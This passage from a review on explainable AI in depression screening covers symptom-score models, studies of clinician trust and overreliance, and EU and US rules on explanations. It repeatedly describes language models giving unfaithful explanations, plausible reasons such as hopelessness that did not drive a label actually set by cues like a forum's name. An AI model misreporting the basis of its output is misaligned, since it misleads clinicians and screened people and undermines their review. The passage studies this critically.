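| Feeling like a failure | 1 | none |
| Concentration | 0 | none |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | none |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 1 | "I don't want to die" |

The total of 11 is above the cut-off of 10, so the screen is positive. If the code uses nothing else, the explanation "flagged because these scores add up to 11" is necessarily true.

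A clinician can see that the last quotation contradicts its score. She changes that score from 1 to 0, and the total falls to 10, which is still positive. Then she notices that the model quoted nothing for tiredness or feeling like a failure. If she sets those scores to 0 as well, the total falls to 7 and the result is no longer positive. With MentaLLaMA, crossing out a bad reason would not change the label.

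This only works if the label really comes from the scores, and in some systems described as symptom-based it doesn't.

### Loosening the constraint

*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) compares models that rely on PHQ-9 symptoms to different degrees. The strictest one counts phrases such as "can't sleep" in a person's Reddit posts and flags anyone above a threshold. In a looser version, nine classifiers score each post for the nine symptoms, and a small neural network turns the scores into a label. Another version adds a tenth score that isn't tied to any symptom, so training can use it for anything that improves the predictions. The last model is plain BERT with no symptom scores.

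This table gives F1 scores in percent for models trained to distinguish members of r/depression from users of r/AskReddit. In the RSDD and eRisk collections, the depressed users had reported a diagnosis.

| Model | Same collection | eRisk | RSDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase count | 46 | 38 | 35 |
| Nine symptom scores | 64 | 41 | 35 |
| Nine scores and a free tenth | 79 | 40 | 21 |
| BERT | 82 | 15 | 22 |

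The nine-score model was 18 points behind BERT on familiar data but well ahead on the other two collections. Adding the free tenth score recovered most of the accuracy on familiar data but eliminated the advantage on RSDD. The tenth score probably reflected something about r/depression that had little to do with the symptoms.

BERT's 15% on eRisk was mainly due to where the cutoff between "yes" and "no" was set, since BERT ranked the users there about as well as the nine-score model did. On RSDD, BERT was worse at the yes-or-no decisions, and its ranking was clearly worse too.

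Even the nine-score model is less transparent than a questionnaire, because a clinician can't recompute a neural network's output by hand. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding up symptoms over two weeks, as the PHQ-9 does, but this performed worse because many two-week windows contained too little evidence.

### Quotations without scores

Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023), in *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, used 1,109 Reddit posts that showed a symptom of depression and 1,998 control posts. The symptoms came from two datasets, one based on the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II), a 21-item questionnaire. Their main model writes "positive" or "negative" and, if the post is positive, copies the passages that support the label, such as "I absolutely hate myself".

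On the combined test set, this model labeled 95% of the posts correctly. Systems in which BERT or MentalBERT chose the label and another model picked the passages scored 95% and 96%. Adding quotations therefore barely reduced accuracy, although a model that labeled every post "negative" would have scored 83%.

But there are no symptom scores here and no rule to combine them, and the output doesn't name the symptom. In the single-model version, the label comes before the quotations, as in MentaLLaMA. In the two-model version, the quotations come from a model that didn't produce the label. The quotations can still show a worker where to look, but deleting one wouldn't change the label.

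### Dep-LLM

In *Dep-LLM*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate the label with a formula. They used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews in which people talked to a human-controlled virtual interviewer.

A language model summarizes what the person said about family, work, mental state and medical history instead of scoring symptoms. It then writes an overall summary. For each of the four themes and the overall summary, it estimates how strongly the material supports "depressive", "healthy" and "neutral", with a reason each time. When one participant described trouble finding a job, the model gave the work theme 65% for "depressive".

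The support for a label is

p = P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + P₅C₅,

where each P is the estimate for one theme and each C is a weight. The weight depends on how certain the model was of each token as it wrote the reason. The system then calculates

δ = (p₊ + p₀) / (p₋ + p₀)

from the support for "depressive" (p₊), "healthy" (p₋) and "neutral" (p₀), and outputs "depressive" if δ is at least 1. With these default settings, the neutral evidence can't change the label, because it adds the same amount to the top and the bottom.

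The label comes from the formula, but an overall impression can easily influence the label. The model receives all five summaries when it scores each theme, and every estimate is already a judgement about depression.

The weights are a bigger problem for a clinician, who cannot check them against the transcript. In one of the paper's cases, the estimates alone give δ = 0.71, which means "healthy". The weights raise it to 1.01, which changes the label to "depressive". The weights also account for most of the improvement in accuracy.

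| System | Correct on DAIC-WOZ |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, asked directly | 70.2% |
| Dep-LLM with Gemma, without the weights | 72.3% |
| MentalBERT | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly | 78.7% |
| Dep-LLM with Gemma, complete | 85.1% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 47 interviews, of which the complete system got 40 right, Claude 37 and MentalBERT 36. Lyu and colleagues also picked Gemma because it did best of 21 models on this same test, which favors their system. On a second collection, the system got one more interview right out of 56 than its best competitors.

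The formula is public, so anyone can examine it. As printed, the weight for a theme is the harmonic mean of all five raw confidence values for that label, divided by the product of the other four values. If all five values equal c, each weight is c / c⁴ = 1 / c³. Doubling every confidence value for "depressive" would therefore divide the support for that label by eight, although Lyu and colleagues wanted to amplify reasons with high confidence values.

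### Twenty-three scores and a regression

*Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) used the same interviews but gave the language model a smaller role. Llama 3.1 answered 23 questions about each interview, one at a time, with a number from 0 to 10. Eight questions covered the symptoms in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on death and self-harm. The others covered language, such as how negative the person sounded, and habits of thought, such as catastrophizing.

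The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the PHQ-8 totals of 140 participants:

predicted PHQ-8 = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₃z₂₃

Each z is one of the 23 scores on a standardized scale, and each w is that score's weight. The formula uses only these 23 scores, and the language model never writes the total. A clinician who disagreed with the sleep score could change it and recalculate.

On 46 test interviews, the prediction was off by 2.91 points on average, compared with 3.46 to 3.80 for earlier text-based models. The same Llama model had an average error of 3.51 when it rated overall severity with one number, which a regression converted to the PHQ-8 scale. On 86 interviews conducted by an automated interviewer, the average error was 2.86 for the more readable design and 3.87 for the single rating. The more readable design was also more accurate here, though its regression used 23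 numbers instead of one.

An error of about three points can still put someone on the wrong side of the cut-off. Some of the scores are also uninformative. Llama gave 137 of the 140 participants an 8 for self-focused language.

The weights are also harder to interpret than they look, because many of the 23 scores rise and fall together. Lee and colleagues therefore report each score's correlation with the final prediction, which is 0.89 for low mood and 0.82 for sleep. But a score with a weight of zero can still correlate strongly with the prediction if it rises and falls with a score that has a large weight. To explain one patient's result, a clinician needs each weight multiplied by the patient's corresponding score.

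### What counting misses

Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, measured the effect of replacing a language model's own judgement with a symptom count. Models marked each PHQ-9 symptom in a Reddit post as present, absent or unclear, and gave a quotation for each one present. A fixed rule then set the label. In a collection partly from depression forums, no symptoms meant "not depressed", one to four meant "moderate", and five or more meant "severe".

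For the two larger models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the count agreed with the annotators about as well as labels the models gave after a chain of thought. It was also much more stable when Chen repeated identical runs on another collection, changing 21 and 29 of 706 labels, compared with 105 and 132 for the chain-of-thought method. Someone contesting a flag could reasonably object if the same post got a different label the next day.

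But the count missed most of the severe cases. In a further test, Chen had three models write a line about each symptom and then choose the label themselves. The models' labels missed 13 to 19 of 50 severe posts, while counting the symptoms in the same lines missed 37 to 44.

The rule requires five symptoms for "severe", but the models found only about two in a typical post. A count also ignores intensity, so mild sadness and complete despair each add one. A service could lower the threshold, but that would cause more false alarms. False alarms were already a problem when the models chose the labels themselves. When they reasoned first, the larger models rated more than half of the posts as more severe than the annotators did.

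### The opacity moves into the scores

Individual symptom scores can be wrong even when a system adds them correctly. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", and ran each on 189 interviews. In an analysis of raters that summed eight symptom scores, the choice of model explained 30% of the variation in totals, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%.

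In one comparison, two models were about equally good at ranking people by depression, but one would flag 24 out of 100 people and the other 80. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points. An auditor who checked only whether the symptom scores were added correctly would miss both problems.

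How a system scores unmentioned symptoms is another hidden choice. The prompt in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) assigns 0 to any symptom that never came up in the conversation. In Lin's study, a similar instruction lowered the typical share flagged by 27 percentage points. Such an instruction would also remove the points for tiredness and feeling like a failure in the invented message. Neither assigning 0 nor inferring a score is obviously right, because people who don't mention their appetite may or may not be eating.

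The scores may not be separate judgements either. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) found that a GPT model's sleep and fatigue ratings depended broadly on other symptoms. In Lin's study, a rater's eight scores usually agreed closely with each other, but how closely they agreed was unrelated to how well the rater identified depressed people. Lin points out that a model can score all the symptoms from one general impression. If that happened with the invented message, correcting the sleep score would leave the other eight scores still based on that impression.

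Quotations help with some of this. In Chen's study, at least 97.7% of the larger models' quotations appeared word for word in the post. But "I hardly sleep" could justify a 2 as easily as a 3, and a real quotation doesn't prove that the model based the score on it. To check this, one can delete the sentence about sleep and score the post again. If the model relied on that sentence, the sleep score should fall but the appetite score shouldn't.

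A service can also adjust the cut-off for its own patients. Lin did this using questionnaire results from 40 participants, which raised the raters' average accuracy from about 60% to 75%. Pairs of raters still disagreed on one person in five.

### Limits of the questionnaire

Even perfect symptom scores would have the questionnaire's weaknesses. The parent of a newborn could still score 12 without being depressed. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the PHQ-9 counts every symptom equally, while clinicians give some more weight.

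The design may also discard useful signals. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) notes that the texts in this field often contain little explicit discussion of symptoms. "I go to work, I come home, I eat something" might worry a good clinician, but it fits none of the nine items well. In the study by Lee and colleagues, adding the 15 questions about language and thinking to the eight about symptoms reduced the average error only from 2.97 to 2.91. Keeping to the questionnaire therefore lost little in that study, but its interviewers asked about symptoms directly, which doesn't happen when someone writes a Reddit post.

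The most dangerous gap is that a total score can miss suicide risk. Someone who writes only "I'm going to kill myself tonight" might score 3 on the last item and 0 on everything else, for a total far below 10. A system based on the PHQ-8 has no item for suicidal thoughts. The service would need a separate rule that alerts a person to any sign of them, whatever the total.

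## What explanations do for clinicians and people screened

A clinician can correct a wrong symptom score only if she notices it, and an explanation could make her either more alert or more trusting. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) studied how trust develops among potential users of such a model. They interviewed five psychologists at a Danish clinic that offers online therapy for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobias. People refer themselves to the clinic and fill in questionnaires, and a team of nine, including the five psychologists, screens them before inviting them to an interview.

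The psychologists tried PrISM, a small neural network, not a language model. It takes answers to six questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, and eight facts about the person's background. It combines the answers into a score for each questionnaire and turns the scores into probabilities for the four treatments. To estimate uncertainty, the software runs the network 100 times with a random 5% of it switched off each time. The screen shows how widely the probabilities spread and lists the factors for and against each treatment. Each psychologist used the system on four invented patients while thinking aloud.

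The explanations were sometimes useful. One patient was afraid of bridges and heights but had low scores on all the questionnaires, which the psychologists usually rely on. The explanation pointed to his answer that he had a phobia. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer, and they could check it in his record immediately.

They also wanted things that PrISM didn't provide. All five wanted to see the patient's own words, which one called the most informative part of an application. They wanted the system to take suicide risk and severity into account, to warn them when its output was uncertain, and to come with evidence of its accuracy. They would let it send clear cases to an interview, but not turn anyone away or make a diagnosis.

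The psychologists also wanted reasons that made causal sense. For one patient, the explanation listed not knowing which treatment to apply for as a strong factor in favor of depression. The psychologists accepted that such patterns could exist in the data, but one complained that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". A language model can process the patient's own words and will readily produce such a story, but the story may have nothing to do with the prediction.

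### Trust that comes from agreement

The psychologists trusted PrISM more as they saw it reach the same conclusions they did. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and then admitted that both of them might be wrong. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may lead to confirmation bias. Four of the five psychologists already used generative AI in their private lives, and a more skeptical group might have been slower to trust PrISM.

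Agreement was weak evidence of accuracy because the developers had trained PrISM on treatments chosen by the clinic's psychologists. If the team tended to mistake one condition for another, PrISM would probably learn the same mistake, and its output would still match their judgments. The participants saw no accuracy figures that might have corrected the impression that agreement meant accuracy.

The same tendency would make a plausible but unfaithful explanation persuasive. Suppose a psychologist reads the invented post, which the screener flagged because of the forum's name. She notices the hopeless last sentence and finds it cited in the explanation too. After fifty posts like this, she might trust the screener a great deal, even though none of the reasons she agreed with had determined a label.

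A faithful explanation, "this post comes from r/depression", would rightly have made her suspicious. The Danish psychologists withheld trust when a factor made no causal sense to them. So a developer who measures success by how much clinicians trust the system has an incentive to replace odd but true reasons with plausible false ones. PrISM limits this problem because its questionnaire scores feed directly into the prediction, whereas MentaLLaMA's explanations have no such constraint.

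### People who receive a prediction

Bottesch, Terhorst and Förster (*Unlocking Empowerment*, 2025) tested explanations on lay people. They built an app that predicts depression risk from phone data, such as calls and movement, and from self-reported sleep, nutrition and social contact. In an online experiment, 409 German-speaking participants each saw the app's prediction for a hypothetical user. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw a LIME explanation, which listed up to ten important factors. A third also saw a counterfactual, which stated what would have had to differ to change the prediction.

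The participants then rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw counterfactuals gave higher ratings than the prediction-only group for intending to use the app, understanding their mental health, and feeling able to improve it. The researchers call the last two "patient empowerment". LIME explanations had no such effect, and neither type made people more likely to say they would act on the app's output.

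The paper charts the group averages and marks the significant differences, but its text gives no effect sizes. Intention to use the app averaged about 3.6 among people who saw a high-risk prediction and 3.4 among the rest. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so the explanations don't seem to have created much enthusiasm.

People can also feel empowered without understanding the prediction. If a counterfactual mentions better sleep, a user may take this as advice for treating depression, but the model had only learned patterns from data on 190 people. This app used a program to search for changes that altered the prediction, but Mayne and colleagues found that language models are often wrong about what would change their own predictions. A false counterfactual might feel just as empowering, since the participants had no way to test it.

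An explanation that makes people keener to use the app doesn't necessarily help them if the app's predictions are often wrong. Its published precision and recall imply that more than half of the test cases were high-risk, compared with 19% of the original data. At the 19% rate, only about 55% of its high-risk predictions would be right. Bottesch and colleagues didn't measure whether participants trusted the right predictions more than the wrong ones.

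In a smaller study, *User Trust in a Depression Screening App* (Shahsavar and Choudhury, 2024), 17 students answered the PHQ-9 questions in an app called My Friendly Mind. The app then showed each student two identical explanations of their score, one labeled as coming from AI and the other as coming from a doctor. Eleven students trusted the one labeled AI more, and six trusted the one labeled as a doctor's more. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

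Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 3.1 for the AI outcome and 3.2 for the doctor's. Shahsavar and Choudhury also recorded the students' brain activity and suggest that those who chose the AI version may have trusted it more "on a cognitive level", but the differences weren't statistically significant. Because the two explanations were the same, the study tested only the effect of the label, not whether a better explanation would have earned more trust.

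People may still want an explanation for its own sake. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) argues that people can become more distressed when they don't understand the reasoning behind their care, and that chatbots may add to the problem. A kind and plausible explanation might relieve that distress even if it were false.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, while reliance is what people do with an AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure of reliance, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. Appropriate reliance is harder to achieve, because people have to accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

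Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an answer and citations from CORA, a system that uses a language model. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The following table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

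| | Physician accepted the advice | Physician rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 110 | 61 |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 17 | 31 |

The physicians accepted correct advice in 110 cases and rejected wrong advice in 31, which are both appropriate reliance. They accepted wrong advice in 17 cases (overreliance) and rejected correct advice in 61 (underreliance). Altogether, they accepted the advice in 127 of the 219 cases, or 58%.

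A hypothetical group of physicians who accepted 79 pieces of correct advice and all 48 pieces of wrong advice would also have a switch fraction of 58%, and they might report just as much trust. But across these 219 cases they would gain a net 31 correct answers, compared with 93 for the real group.

The physicians also rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer. When their own answer had been wrong and CORA's was right, they accepted CORA's 77% of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When their own answer had been right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own 92% of the time if they thought no citation supported CORA's, and 35% of the time if they thought at least one did.

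That last figure comes from only 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already leaning towards the answer may have rated its citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of harmful reliance are imprecise and observational. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about explanations that quote the patient. A quotation can be genuine and relevant without justifying the label, as with "I don't want to die" and a score on suicidal thoughts.

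The same behavior could do more harm in screening, where most flags may be wrong. Suppose the worker with 200 flags would at first dismiss all 140 wrong ones and 20 of the 60 right ones. If explanations changed her mind as often as CORA changed the physicians', she would correctly reverse 13 of the 20 mistaken dismissals but wrongly accept about 50 of the 140 wrong flags. That might be an acceptable trade, because an unnecessary call usually does less harm than an untreated depression. But she would have about 63 more people to call, most of them not depressed, and a survey of her trust in the system wouldn't reveal the problem.

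### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

CORA always came with citations, so the dermatology study had no comparison without them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation in a randomized experiment. They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

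The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, though the interval for the 7.2-point difference is wide (0.3 to 14.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on how often the radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. The table gives ranges because the researchers counted cases with right explanations separately from cases with wrong ones. For the ranked list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.

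| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning looks much safer than the ranked list, but it made the radiologists no better at rejecting wrong advice than a bare diagnosis did. It did make them more likely to follow right advice. The advice was also slightly better, since GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the bare diagnosis.

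The researchers tried to separate these effects. The step-by-step group still did better after they adjusted statistically for the correctness of GPT-4's output. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the output was equally right or wrong in all formats, though this left fewer cases in which the format could matter.

The quality of the reasoning also made little difference. The radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 91% of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94% of the time when it contained errors. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different cases. But if the radiologists had been checking each step, the errors should have made some of them hesitate. The experiment included no cases in which correct reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, so it can't show how they would have responded to one.

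Spitzer and colleagues suggest a problem with having a model offer several possible diagnoses and leave the decision to the clinician. A ranked list of five may look complete and stop physicians from considering anything else. Herrewijnen and colleagues had proposed a different format, with evidence for and against each diagnosis, which might work better.

Other experiments also give little reason to think that explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. It also cites Jabbour and colleagues, who found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't prevent this.

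Experience also only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

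None of these experiments involved mental health. Screening for depression could be harder, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is difficult to check. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but a worker may have to arrange an interview to check a flag on a Reddit post. Lay people are probably even worse off. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, lay people's trust in ChatGPT-5's medical answers was almost unrelated to how accurate physicians thought the answers were.

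### What European law requires

Only 6 of the 35 mental health AI studies that Kandeel and colleagues reviewed addressed legal or regulatory compliance. Yet the EU's highest court has been fairly specific about what an explanation must contain.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a credit case, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the credit agency had arrived at it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

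The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. Telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the agency believed this would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

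It is hard to see how an unfaithful explanation could satisfy the judgment's words "actually applied." If the forum's name determined the flag on the man who asked about his brother, an explanation that cites hopelessness doesn't describe the principle applied to his data, however clearly it is written. This is an inference, because the judgment doesn't mention language models.

A tested counterfactual would come much closer. If the service told him that removing the forum's name had changed the label, he could understand this without seeing any code and use it to contest the flag.

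The GDPR rule applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, so it doesn't cover every screening score. It usually wouldn't apply if a clinician reads the message and decides for herself. But in an earlier credit case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held in December 2023 that a score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

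If the worker calls everyone the screener flags and nobody else, her review may be too superficial to count, so an explanation that persuades her to accept nearly every label could bring the score under the rule. A friendly phone call might not be a significant enough consequence for the rule to apply, but a refusal of treatment or a police visit after a suicide flag probably would be. People the screener doesn't flag may have a strong claim if they lose access to care without anyone reading what they wrote. The Danish psychologists' condition that software should never turn people away would prevent this.

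Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only certain uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. It doesn't cover a depression screener that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

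Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it isn't clear that the postponement applies to it.

Where Article 86 applies, a service might meet it without a faithful explanation from the model. It could truthfully tell someone that software flagged their message, and that a nurse then read it and called because they mentioned not eating. These are the main elements of her decision. But if she called only because of the flag, this account would be false.

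### The FDA and independent review

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Software that fails this test is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device. The exemption applies only to recommendations for health professionals, so an app that tells lay users their predicted risk of depression doesn't qualify.

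The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but the condition is in the statute and didn't change. To help clinicians with their review, the guidance recommends plain-language information about how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it has performed in studies, none of which is provided by a generated paragraph about one patient's hopelessness.

An unfaithful explanation might be good enough if "the basis" means the medical evidence for the recommendation. A clinician who reads that someone has stopped eating can find the passage that says so, consider other causes and reach her own conclusion, regardless of what led the model to its label.

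If "the basis" means what the software used, a clinician given an explanation that cites something else would be reviewing the wrong thing. This seems the better reading, because the law refers to the basis of the software's recommendation, not to any argument that happens to support it. Suppose the forum's name produced the flag but the explanation cites poor sleep. The clinician might agree that poor sleep is worrying and accept the flag, without getting the chance to object that a forum's name is no reason to suspect depression.

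Even a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee an independent review. The radiologists could read GPT-4's reasoning and still followed about three in ten of its wrong diagnoses, even with no time limit. The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance warned that people are more likely to over-rely on software when they have to act urgently. When someone may be suicidal, a worker may have only minutes to decide, leaving little time to look for evidence that the explanation left out.
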